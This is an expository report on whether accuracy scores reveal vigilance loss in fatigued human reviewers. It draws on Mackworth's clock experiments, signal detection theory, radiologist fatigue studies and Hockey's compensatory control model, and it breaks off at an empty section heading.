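# Whether accuracy measures reveal vigilance loss in fatigued human reviewers

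## Vigilance, fatigue and the ways of scoring a reviewer

Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. Baggage screeners, factory inspectors, radiologists and proofreaders all need it, because their job is to find the few faults in material that is nearly all sound. Such work is easy for short periods. Anyone can spot a spelling mistake in a single sentence, as Shalev (2022) points out in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, but spotting one in a long text is harder.

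Suppose a reviewer checks 500 items a day, about ten of them faulty, and an audit finds that 95% of the decisions are correct in both the morning and the late afternoon. This percentage is the reviewer's accuracy, the share of correct decisions across faulty and sound items together. If it holds steady, the reviewer is making mistakes at about the same rate in the afternoon as in the morning. But the reviewer may be missing more faults while wrongly flagging fewer sound items, or may be exhausted and working much harder for the same result. How much one can conclude from a steady score therefore depends on what goes into it and on what one means by a loss of vigilance.

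### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on the airborne radar. The radar observers were well trained and had strong reasons to care, yet they overlooked more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He published his main experiment in 1948.

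Mackworth built a simplified imitation of the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it took a double step, which the observer had to report. Shalev gives the frequency as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. PsyToolkit, a collection of ready-made psychology experiments, says double steps made up just over half a percent of all movements, which is closer to the half-hour figure.

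*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when some observers watched for two hours without a break, their detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer signals, or detect them more slowly, as time on task grows. Time on task is how long a person has worked, or how many items they have handled, since their last break.

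Mackworth also tried ways of preventing the fall in detections. Shalev reports that observers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Another group had to listen for a telephone while they watched. They did worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, their detections rose sharply. The call could not have improved their eyesight, so they must still have been able to detect at least some of the signals they had been missing. A further group was told to expect more signals while a second display showed an aircraft in a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference.

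Mackworth scored his observers only on the signals. If he had scored accuracy over all steps, he might have found almost no decline. At one step a second, a half-hour contains 1,800 steps, of which only 12 are signals, so leaving a step unreported is nearly always correct. An observer who misses two signals in one half-hour and three in the next, with no false reports, makes 1,798 correct decisions and then 1,797. Accuracy drops from 99.89% to 99.83%, while the share of signals caught drops from 83% to 75%.

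### Three kinds of fatigue, and boredom

People use the word "fatigue" for three different conditions: the drop in detection that Mackworth's observers showed within half an hour, the state of a reviewer at the end of an eight-hour shift, and that of one who slept four hours the night before.

Fatigue from time on task builds up during an unbroken stretch of work, while fatigue from lost sleep is present before work begins. The review *Fatigue in Aviation* attributes mental fatigue mainly to time on task and mental workload, and sleepiness mainly to lost sleep, hours awake and a disrupted body clock. The two are mixed at the end of a working day, when a person has worked for many hours and been awake for a long time. Their combined effect may be more than a simple sum. Goel, Abe and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive workload and sleep restriction interact to influence sleep homeostatic responses*,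 concluded that short sleep and heavy mental work interact to affect how the body regulates its need for sleep.

*A Review of Representative Tests Used for the Quantitative Measurements of Behavior-Decrement* (Finan, Finan and Hartson, 1949), a survey for the US Air Force, already put tests given after sleep deprivation, after hours of driving and after repetitive work under separate headings, and treated the decline that occurs during a task separately. Five studies in the survey found that sleep-deprived people reacted to a simple stimulus as fast as usual. A study of truck drivers found that they reacted more slowly the longer they had been driving. Later researchers used a more demanding test of sleep-deprived people, in which a person responds repeatedly to a stimulus that appears at random intervals, and found that sleep loss reliably slows responses and makes people miss some stimuli.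 The choice of test probably explains much of why the five earlier studies found no effect.

Boredom is another state that can lead to the same missed signals. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, describes two rival explanations of the decrement. According to overload theories, watching uses up a limited supply of attention, so performance should decline more steeply when the task is more demanding. Underload theories predict a steeper decline when the task is less demanding, because watching is so dull that people begin to do it mindlessly.

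In practice these states are hard to separate. To get usable ratings from people with sleep apnoea, *Impact of CPAP Therapy on Cognition and Fatigue* had to define cognitive fatigue for participants as a need to stop sustained mental effort without any urge to fall asleep, and sleepiness as a tendency to doze off. Tasks that bring on one state also tend to bring on the others. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, all three tasks meant to tire people also left them, on average, sleepier, more bored and less motivated. A reviewer who reports being tired could therefore mean any of these.

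Some definitions of fatigue nearly answer this report's question in advance. *Seafarer fatigue*, a review of research on ships' crews, cites a working definition of fatigue as a decline in capacities that reduces a person's ability to work safely and effectively. By that definition, a fatigued reviewer whose work has not suffered is close to a contradiction. The question only makes sense if one can identify fatigue without looking at the score, from hours worked, hours slept, the person's own report or bodily signs. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* offers a better starting point, describing the common ground among definitions as an unpleasant but useful sensation that exertion brings on and that may or may not come with a decline in performance.

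### Two meanings of "vigilance loss"

The word "vigilance" has the same ambiguity. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of research, a change in vigilance means primarily a decline in detecting and responding to occasional targets. By this definition, a reviewer who catches as many faults as before, and as quickly, has lost no vigilance. Speed belongs in the definition because it can change too. In a 1958 experiment described in the same history, people took longer to respond to signals as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on. An accuracy score does not record whether a correct answer was late.

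Hemmerich and colleagues instead define vigilance as a state of directed monitoring that researchers infer from performance but cannot reduce to it. On this definition, a person's state of attention could worsen while detection stayed level, for instance because the person made an extra effort to keep it there. Mackworth's own definition, which they quote, also describes a state, a "psychological readiness to perceive and respond", though he measured reported double steps.

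A reviewer may also catch fewer faults with no loss of attention, because they have decided to flag only the most obvious ones.

A well-known anecdote shows that a vigilance score can fail to reflect a person's vigilance. In 1952, according to Gizmodo, researchers gave the clock test to people on consecutive nights without sleep, and one participant, Brian Shackel, did not get worse. Nobody had asked him how he did it, but years later Shackel, himself a psychologist, explained that instead of watching in the intended way, he had paced the room and counted the clicks. When the count and the pointer's position disagreed, he knew that a double step had occurred. The test allowed 15 seconds for a response, so he was usually in time. This is one man's recollection, retold by a popular outlet, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. But his score did stay flat, and it would have been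 wrong to take that as proof that sleeplessness had not affected his watchfulness.

Whether accuracy reveals vigilance loss depends on what the loss means. If it means that reviewers detect a smaller share of faults, the question is whether accuracy follows detection closely enough to show the drop, which is largely a matter of arithmetic. If it means that their attention has worsened, even a complete record of the faults they caught and missed might not be enough to show it, and one needs evidence from outside the score.

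### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer who must flag or pass each item can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows these four outcomes for 1,000 items, which is two days' work for the reviewer described at the start.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty (20) | Hit: 18 | Miss: 2 |
| Item is sound (980) | False alarm: 49 | Correct rejection: 931 |

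Four rates follow from these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Accuracy is hits plus correct rejections, divided by all items: 949 out of 1,000, or 94.9%.

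Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on the two kinds of item, and prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)

At 2% prevalence, a reviewer who passed every item without looking would score 98% on accuracy, because 98% of the items are sound. That is higher than the careful reviewer's score in the table.

The detection rate on its own does not have this defect, but it can fall for two different reasons. The reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty that vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) gives a short introduction. Each item gives the reviewer some evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average,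 but the amount varies, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. Plotted along a scale of evidence, the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer sets a cut-off on the scale and flags whatever lies above it.

Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, whatever their readiness to flag. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence the reviewer demands before flagging. (Some papers report a related measure, β, instead.) If the curves have the same width, both numbers follow from the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

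d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and percentages under 50% give negative numbers. For the reviewer in the table, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of about 2.93. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing the sign gives a c of about 0.18. A c of zero would put the cut-off midway between the two curves, and a higher c means fewer flags, so this reviewer leans slightly towards letting items pass.

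Now suppose that the reviewer tires and misses five of the 20 faults instead of two. The detection rate has dropped from 90% to 75%. What happens to accuracy depends entirely on the false alarms, as these invented cases show:

| Reviewer | Faults missed | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | 49 | 94.9% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Tired, discriminates less well | 5 | 147 | 84.8% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
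| Tired, more reluctant to flag | 5 | 12 | 98.3% | 2.92 | 0.79 |
| Tired, some of both | 5 | 46 | 94.9% | 2.35 | 0.50 |

When a tired reviewer misses three more faults, accuracy can fall by ten points, rise by more than three, or stay the same. In the last case, the reviewer misses three more of the 20 faults but raises three fewer false alarms among the 980 sound items, so the total number of errors doesn't change. An auditor who saw only the accuracy figures would think that one tired reviewer had got worse, another had improved and the third had not changed.

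The word "sensitivity" regularly causes confusion in this literature because it means the detection rate in medicine but usually means d' in psychology. *Beyond detection rate* and *Vigilance and Target Detection* both use it in the psychological sense. The reviewer who has only become more reluctant to flag has lost 15 percentage points of sensitivity in the medical sense, but practically none in the psychological sense.

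## The view that the loss shows up as missed signals

Many vigilance researchers would expect vigilance loss to lower a tired reviewer's detection rate, as it did for Mackworth's observers. On this view, anyone who counts the missed faults should notice the loss, and an auditor who sees no drop in detection has good reason to think that the reviewer's vigilance held. Laboratory experiments strongly support this view, and studies of professional reviewers also support it, though less consistently.

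### Two theories with the same prediction

*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) describes resource theory, a form of overload theory, as the dominant explanation of the vigilance decrement. According to this theory, mental work uses up capacity that needs time to recover. A long watch leaves no time for that, because the next item arrives by the time the observer has examined the last one, compared it with a standard and made a decision. Capacity is used up faster than it recovers, so less remains for each new item and the observer starts to miss signals.

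According to resource theory, then, watching is hard work even though very little happens. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which a more demanding task produced a steeper fall, and one in which lost sleep made the fall worse, as expected if people began the task with less capacity.

Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed the main underload theory in 1997. They argued that repetitive work turns responding into a routine, so people withdraw their attention without meaning to, a state they called "mindlessness". Other researchers add that attention drifts to the person's own thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence for these theories too: people have done worse on an easy watching task than on two tasks at once, they report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they do better when the task is more varied or engaging.

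Some experiments show that harder tasks make the decline worse, and others show that easier tasks do. In one experiment, performance declined when demand was high or low, but not when it was moderate, though other researchers have not always replicated this. In 2015, Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two theories by proposing that the mind wanders by default, that keeping it on a task takes deliberate control, and that this control weakens over time.

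The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist. A reviewer whose capacity has run down or whose mind has wandered will miss faults, so both theories predict a fall in detection that an auditor could measure.

### Hard work or mindlessness

*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested which theory describes people better. The team included three leading proponents of resource theory, Joel Warm, Gerald Matthews and Raja Parasuraman, so it was not neutral.

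Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. For 50 minutes, images of parts appeared on a screen 20 times a minute, each for a fifth of a second. Each part was a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. In a good part, both small dots were 1 cm from the large one, and in a damaged part, one of them was 1.5 cm away. Five percent of the parts were damaged.

Half of the students did the standard task and pressed a key whenever they saw a damaged part. The other half did a version that Robertson's group had developed to encourage mindlessness, in which they pressed the key for every part except the damaged ones. Since 19 parts in 20 were good, pressing should have become automatic.

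Some students in each group then rated their mental workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The rest filled in a stress questionnaire before and after the task. The researchers gave the same questionnaires to other students who had sorted playing cards for four minutes, to check that the questionnaires could pick out an easy task.

Detections fell over the 50 minutes in both versions. The two groups of inspectors rated their workload almost identically, near the top of the scale, while the card sorters rated theirs near the bottom. Both inspector groups also finished more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norms, with no significant difference between them. They came to think more often about how well they were doing, by about 0.8 standard deviations in the standard version and 0.7 in the other.

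If the students had stopped thinking about the task, they should have found it easy and worried less about their performance. Instead, they found it hard and worried more, which is good evidence against the idea that people get through a watch mindlessly and without strain. It is weaker evidence against the idea that attention drifts some of the time. A single rating after 50 minutes cannot show what a student was thinking when a particular damaged part went by, and people may find a dull task tiring because they have to keep bringing their attention back to it. The drop in engagement fits an underload theory quite well.

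Grier and colleagues also found that detection fell less in the version that should have encouraged mindlessness, but the scoring makes it hard to count this result against Robertson's theory. In that version, failing to press counted as detecting a damaged part, so a student who never pressed would have had a perfect detection rate. The students failed to press for 15.8% of the good parts, compared with a false alarm rate of 3.0% in the standard version, so some of their "detections" were probably accidental failures to press.

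### How much detection falls, and how soon

The typical loss is modest and happens early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a review sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research, pooled the results of 37 studies published between 1950 and 1971. All the studies used simple visual signals, and the observers knew roughly where a signal would appear but not when. Teichner found no pattern when he plotted all the results together, and sorting the studies by how often signals came or how long they lasted did not help much. He found one only when he grouped the studies by how well the observers had detected signals at the start.

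On average, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss occurred in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The loss was larger when observers started out better. In the studies with starting rates of 90 to 99%, detection levelled off at around 70%, whereas those with starting rates of 30 to 39% showed no decline. Good reviewers belong with the first group, so the average may understate their risk.

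These figures are rough. Few of the studies had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, so Teichner took the best result from the first half-hour as the starting level. He admitted that his estimates of that level were "undoubtedly in large error". If the baseline is the highest of several early scores, later scores will tend to be lower by chance alone, which would make the average loss look bigger than it was.

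Another choice had the reverse effect. Teichner left out the experiments in which people watched a continuously sweeping clock hand for brief pauses, because the losses there were usually far larger than in other experiments. He thought that following a moving hand tired the eyes, a separate process from losing vigilance. The length of the pause also made a big difference. In an experiment Baker published in 1963, detection dropped steeply when the pauses were very short, but much less when they lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. A moment's inattention is enough to miss a signal that lasts a fifth of a second, but a typing error stays on the page until the proofreader moves on.

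Two sets of results in the review came from simulated radar, the kind of work that had started the field, and neither showed a decline. Teichner also pointed out that most participants in vigilance experiments have had very little practice, while real radar observers get a great deal.

When faults are rare, even a 10-point drop in the detection rate would barely change an accuracy score. The view that scores reveal vigilance loss is therefore plausible only if the score is the detection rate.

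### Memory, pace and deadlines

Some tasks produce a much steeper fall than others. In 1979 Parasuraman singled out two features that control whether d' declines during a watch: memory load and event rate (the number of items per minute). Other researchers dispute that d' declines. Later researchers have added a third feature. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, summarise the literature as showing a steeper decline when items come quickly, when the task loads working memory, and when the signals are hard to make out.

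In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs is on the screen, as when judging whether two lines are the same length. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the item with a remembered standard, as when judging whether a single line is longer than usual. Much professional reviewing is successive. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, among other work, for the finding that detection typically falls more steeply in successive tasks. Resource theorists take this as evidence that memory draws on its own resource, which can also run down.

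Gartenberg's team suspected a simpler explanation. Comparing an item with something in memory may take longer, and most vigilance experiments count a correct answer as a miss if it comes after a deadline. If people slow down as they tire, those doing the slower task will start missing the deadline first.

To test this, the team had students play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes and watch pairs of letters that were far enough apart to require an eye movement. One group pressed a key if the letters differed in shape or colour, which they could see by looking at both. The other group pressed it for a red "p" together with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers had adjusted the display time for each student beforehand so that everyone started at about the same level. When they counted correct answers regardless of speed, accuracy declined no more steeply on the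 memory task than on the other. A difference between the tasks appeared only when they applied a deadline.

This is one experiment with 57 students, and it tested a prediction of the researchers' own model, in which fatigue briefly interrupts thinking. Still, it suggests that people did notice some of the "missed signals" in earlier experiments, but too late. Such delays are a form of vigilance loss, and they may be what matters for a radar operator or a driver. But a reviewer without a deadline can catch the fault a second later and still get full credit, so an audit of such work probably won't show the full loss measured in the laboratory.

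### Radiologists after a day's work

Students with little practice and nothing at stake might give up sooner than professionals would, so radiologists are a better test. The best-known experiment on them, *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), found that readers were worse at detecting fractures late in the day. Forty radiologists and trainee radiologists looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which contained one. They did this once before any clinical work and once after a full day of it. In the later session they also reported more fatigue, and their eyes focused less accurately.

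The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure in medicine. This area is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen examination with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average area was 0.885 in the morning and 0.852 after work. Out of 100 such pairs, the readers would have put 11 or 12 in the wrong order in the morning and about 15 after work.

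Because the area does not depend on how much evidence a reader demands before flagging, a reader who merely becomes more cautious will keep the same score. This makes the result awkward for anyone who thinks that tired people only become more reluctant to flag. The area can also be converted into d':

area = Φ(d' / √2)

Φ is the inverse of z. If the curves for sound and fractured bones have the same width, d' fell from about 1.70 to 1.48.

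That loss is real but small. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, quotes Krupinski as saying that it was about 4% and that 40 readers and 60 examinations were "just sufficient" to detect it.

The readers did the same test in the morning and after work, so the difference between the two sessions combines the effects of a day of reading images, more hours awake and the time of day. The experiment cannot show whether a reader does worse on the sixtieth examination than on the first, which is what resource theory is about. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) point out in *Fatigue in radiology* that nobody checked whether performance fell most in the readers who felt most tired.

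Two years later, the same group ran a similar experiment with chest CT scans, *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012). Twenty-two radiologists and 22 residents looked for small lumps (nodules) in 100 scans that scrolled past at a preset speed. Accuracy was again lower after work, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the decline, from 79% to 75%, occurred among the residents, while the fully qualified radiologists' accuracy did not differ between morning and evening. Krupinski's team suggested that fatigue might affect readers less if they could control the display. The team also ran a short test with free scrolling, in which search time did not change, but they did not measure accuracy in that test, so their suggestion remained untested.

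Other comparisons that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review range from no effect to a large one. Twenty radiologists who had worked for eight hours found major fractures in patients with multiple injuries as well as 20 rested colleagues, with areas of 0.945 and 0.944. In another experiment, 12 radiologists and residents read bone X-rays on a normal day and again after an overnight shift, and their accuracy dropped from 0.926 to 0.806. This drop is more than three times the one in Krupinski's fracture study, but a night shift involves lost sleep as well as long hours.

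Some hospital records also support this view. In one study of residents on shifts of more than ten hours, about 2% of the preliminary reports from the last two hours contained a major discrepancy with the final report, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations found more major discrepancies on longer shifts and in the later part of a shift. However, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no statistically significant overall effect of the time of day, although a later correction to the paper still describes residents as making more errors at night.

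### Radiologists within a single session

Detecting the vigilance decrement in professionals requires comparing the beginning of a session with its end. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues made this comparison using the raw data from six earlier studies, including both of Krupinski's. In the three longest sessions, readers became less inclined to call a case abnormal as the session went on.

The largest change was in the chest CT data, where the detection rate fell by 41 percentage points over 100 scans. Among scans that contained a nodule, readers were certain there was none in 10% of cases in the first 25 scans and 41% in the last 25. If these figures reflect fatigue, any auditor who tracked detections would notice it.

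The results from the other long sessions are less clear. Over 100 chest X-rays, the detection rate fell by 8 points and the false alarm rate by 5, though the second change could have been chance. Since half of the X-rays were abnormal, the drop in false alarms would have offset most of the drop in detection, lowering accuracy by only 1.5 points. Over the 60 bone examinations, the detection rate hardly changed while the false alarm rate fell by 27 points, so the readers were making fewer mistakes by the end. The shorter mammogram sessions showed no sign of a decline. Neither rate changed significantly over 50 cases, and the readers improved on both over 27 cases.

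Case order may also explain some or all of the 41-point drop. Most of these studies, including the CT one, used only a few case orders. If the harder nodules happened to come late in those orders, detection would have fallen even among alert readers. The bone study gave each reader a different random order, and its detection rate was the only one that stayed almost level over a long session.

The readers in all six studies also knew they were in an experiment, and they saw far more abnormal cases than they would in a clinic. By contrast, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* analyzed mammograms from over a million women in real screening and found that detection did not fall even after 200 cases without a break.

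## The view that extra effort hides the loss

If a reviewer catches as many faults in the last hour of a session as in the first, they may have worked harder to do so. On this view, fatigue makes the work more difficult, but people who sense that they are slipping can compensate with extra effort, at least for a while. An auditor who counted every missed fault could then overlook the loss, because it would appear in the reviewer's body, mood or working methods, or in whatever they did next.

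The psychologist Edward Thorndike argued in 1900 that tired people rarely do worse as long as they are willing to try harder. The most influential modern version of this idea is the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey published in 1997.

### Hockey's compensatory control model

In this model, a person doing a task works somewhat like a heating system with a thermostat. Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe the steps:

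1. The person has a target, an internal standard for how good the work should be. Someone checking contracts might aim to find every missing clause.
2. A routine control loop keeps performance near the target. It relies on well-practised skills and takes little effort, so the person feels no strain.
3. A monitor registers that the task now demands more than routine control can supply, because performance has started to fall short of the target.
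4. A supervisory loop takes over. The person can now add effort, which protects the work but causes strain and discomfort, or lower the target, which preserves comfort but lets performance drop.

Suppose the contract reviewer normally catches 18 of 20 faults but, after four hours, is on course to catch only 15. Concentrating harder may bring the number back to 18. The reviewer could also close the gap between performance and target by accepting 15 as good enough. The detection rate falls only in the second case.

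Effort is unpleasant, so people need a reason to make it. In Hockey's model the reason is mainly the satisfaction of achieving a goal, though pay and other rewards can play a part. A tired person therefore puts extra effort into the main task, because it is the one their goal is about and usually the one a supervisor checks, and saves effort on other tasks. A reviewer who did not care about finding faults would have no reason to do this, and might start missing faults early and still feel fine at the end of the day.

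In Hockey's model, unlike in resource theory, detection can drop while a person still has spare capacity, because they are no longer willing to make the effort to use it.

### Latent decrements

When people protect their main task from fatigue, they incur losses that appear outside the main performance measure. Hockey called this a latent decrement. Mandrick, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2016) summarise the losses he had in mind in *Neural and psychophysiological correlates of human performance under stress*.

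Tired reviewers may keep up their main task but neglect side tasks. A lawyer's assistant who checks emails for confidential material might also have to record a reason for each flag and mark duplicates. Late in the day, the assistant may flag emails as accurately as before but write "confidential" as the reason every time and stop marking duplicates. An audit of the flags alone would not show this decline.

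Fatigued reviewers may also switch to a less demanding strategy, often one that relies less on memory. A contract reviewer might begin the day by reading each document through while keeping its definitions in mind, and end it by searching for a few risky phrases. Both methods will find a missing liability clause, but only careful reading is likely to reveal that a term on page 40 contradicts its definition on page 3. If such contradictions are rare, the reviewer's detection rate could stay level for weeks after the change.

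The extra effort can have physical and emotional effects, such as a faster heartbeat, tense muscles or a feeling of strain. A radiologist might find as many tumours in the last 50 mammograms as in the first 50 but finish with a headache and a short temper. Researchers have looked for signs of fatigue in mammogram readers' eyelids, which a camera can record during the work.

Finally, later tasks may show after-effects. A radiologist who has kept up their standard through a long list of scans may then write up a complicated case by copying an old report. Early researchers had trouble finding after-effects because people who took a short test after a long period of work generally did about as well as usual. They may have been able to rouse themselves for a short test. Hockey expected after-effects to appear when people could choose between a hard and an easy way of doing the later task, since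 tired people would tend to choose the easy one.

### Effectiveness and efficiency

The psychologists Michael Eysenck and Manuel Calvo made a similar argument about anxiety in 1992. According to their theory, worry takes up some of a person's working memory, but it also motivates them to try harder, so anxious people often perform as well as calm ones. To describe what they lose, Eysenck and Calvo distinguished effectiveness, which is the quality of the result, from efficiency, which is the result relative to the effort:

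efficiency = effectiveness / effort

A reviewer might catch 90% of faults in both the morning and the afternoon, but rate their effort at 40 out of 100 in the morning and 60 in the afternoon. Their effectiveness has not changed, but their efficiency, the detection rate divided by effort, has fallen by a third, from 2.25 to 1.5. The size of the fall means little, because a rating of 60 may not represent one and a half times as much effort as a rating of 40. Its direction is still informative, but accuracy and the detection rate cannot show it because they measure only effectiveness.

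In 1989, Peter Hancock and Joel Warm, a proponent of resource theory, added a model of when stress affects comfort and performance. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) explains that, in this model, people can adapt to stress within certain ranges, and their performance progressively fails beyond them. The range for comfort is narrower than the range for performance. Szalma and Teo (2012) write that, as stress increases, people therefore begin to feel strained, show bodily arousal and put in extra effort before their results suffer.

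If reviewers always become uncomfortable before their performance drops, their complaints are an early warning, and an auditor who waits for missed faults will notice the problem late. The model also limits how much effort can hide, because performance fails too under enough stress. In Hockey's model, however, performance can drop first. A person who lowers their target at the first sign of difficulty stays comfortable while the work gets worse, so the absence of complaints would not be reassuring.

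### Performance under the threat of noise

Mandrick's team ran two experiments to test whether stress strains the body even when performance does not decline, with 14 and 20 students from aviation and aerospace schools in Toulouse. A new sum, such as 15 + 40, appeared every three seconds. The students pressed one button if the answer matched a target and another if it did not. In the easiest version, the target was always 50. In the harder versions, it was the answer to the previous sum or the one before that, so the students had to calculate and remember at the same time.

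In some runs, the students knew that an unpleasant 95-decibel sound might play for seven seconds at any moment. The researchers discarded the blocks in which a sound played. They compared 12 of the remaining blocks with 12 from a run without any threat, so that they could study the effect of expecting a sound without the distraction of hearing one.

The harder versions lowered d', so the test could show a decline. The threat of noise had no significant effect on d' or on the number of sums the students left unanswered. But it raised their heart rate by about one beat per minute and increased blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, which is heavily involved in memory and self-control. Their pupils also widened less in response to each sum, which Mandrick and colleagues took as a sign that the students had fewer mental resources left for the calculation.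 The team concluded that the students had maintained their effectiveness at the expense of their efficiency.

The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Nervousness raises people's heart rate whether or not they are trying harder. The researchers discuss the possibility that the extra prefrontal activity came from keeping calm. This extra activity also appeared to be largest in the easiest version, where the students should have had the least need to compensate, although the difference between versions was not statistically significant. Average pupil width over a whole block, a common measure of sustained effort, increased with difficulty but not with threat. The students rated the task's difficulty only after training, so no ratings show whether the threat made them feel that they were working harder.

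A later brain-scanning experiment by members of the same group suggests another explanation. In *Facing successfully high mental workload and stressors*, Causse, Lepron and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people a similar task under a stronger threat, using the sounds that each person had rated most unpleasant. Performance again held up, and activity increased in brain regions involved in the task, as one would expect from extra effort. But activity also fell sharply in the regions that process sound, which Causse and colleagues thought was the most likely reason performance did not suffer. The participants may have kept up their scores largely by shutting out the threat. That could also take effort, but a reviewer cannot deal with fatigue in the same way.

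Neither experiment was about fatigue. The blocks of sums lasted 36 seconds, and Mandrick's team gave the students five-minute breaks to stop them getting tired. The experiments show that people's bodies can respond to a mild stress that leaves their scores unchanged, but they don't show whether the same is true of a reviewer in the sixth hour of a shift.

### Felt fatigue and muscle recordings

Salomone, Burle and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 23 people who did two tiring tasks in a row in *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue*. Testing lasted about 80 minutes in total.

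The first task lasted about 24 minutes. Letters and digits appeared alternately, and participants had to say whether each digit was odd or even and whether each letter matched the one before last. The researchers set the speed for each person. One group worked at the fastest pace at which they had scored at least 85% in an earlier session, and the other had 50% more time for each item.

Participants' average fatigue on a visual rating scale rose from 30.7 before the task to 58.5 after it in the fast group, and from 20.6 to 40.3 in the slow group. Accuracy on both parts of the task stayed level throughout. Salomone and colleagues point out that Hockey's model predicts this pattern, because feeling tired is supposed to accompany the effort that keeps performance up.

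However, by the end the participants were also answering about 50 milliseconds faster on each part of the task, which the researchers attribute to learning. If practice made the task easier while fatigue made it harder, accuracy could have stayed level without extra effort. Participants rated their effort only once, after the task, so the ratings cannot show whether it had increased.

For the next 45 minutes, a red or blue circle appeared on the left or right of the screen, and participants had to press a button with the left or right thumb depending on its colour. The circle's position was irrelevant, but people tend to respond with the hand on the same side as the circle. That was the wrong hand on half of the trials, so participants had to suppress that tendency.

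Electrodes over the thumb muscles picked up impulses too weak to press the button, so the researchers could see when someone began to respond with the wrong thumb but corrected themselves in time. Such a trial would count as correct in an accuracy score. The researchers calculated the share of wrong impulses that people corrected and compared the first third of the task with the last.

The usual measures changed little. Average accuracy was about one percentage point lower in the last third, a difference that was not statistically significant, and response times were the same. But muscle recordings showed that, on trials where the circle was on the wrong side, people corrected 81% of their wrong impulses in the first third and only 76% in the last. Over all trials, the share with a wrong impulse rose from 25% to 28%. People also started to move their thumbs 9 milliseconds sooner but took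 7 milliseconds longer to complete the press, which nearly cancelled out in the total response time.

Accuracy scores had therefore hidden a real change, but Salomone's team did not attribute this to extra effort. Suppressing an impulse takes effort, and the participants were doing less of it while starting their responses sooner and guessing more often. The researchers concluded that people had put in less effort as they tired. They had drifted towards a less demanding way of working, one of Hockey's latent decrements, with little effect on their scores.

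The change shows up in ordinary accuracy when the trials are split by type. Accuracy fell only on trials where the circle was on the wrong side, and the gap between the two types grew from three percentage points to five. An auditor who separated difficult items from easy ones might notice a similar decline without using electrodes.

The study also gives weak evidence of an after-effect. People who reported more effort on the first task tended to lose more of their ability to correct wrong impulses during the second. But the researchers tested many such relationships in a small sample, and this one was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They found no relationship between how tired people felt and how much their performance changed, so a reviewer's reported tiredness may be a poor guide to the size of the hidden loss.

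### Effort that people hold back

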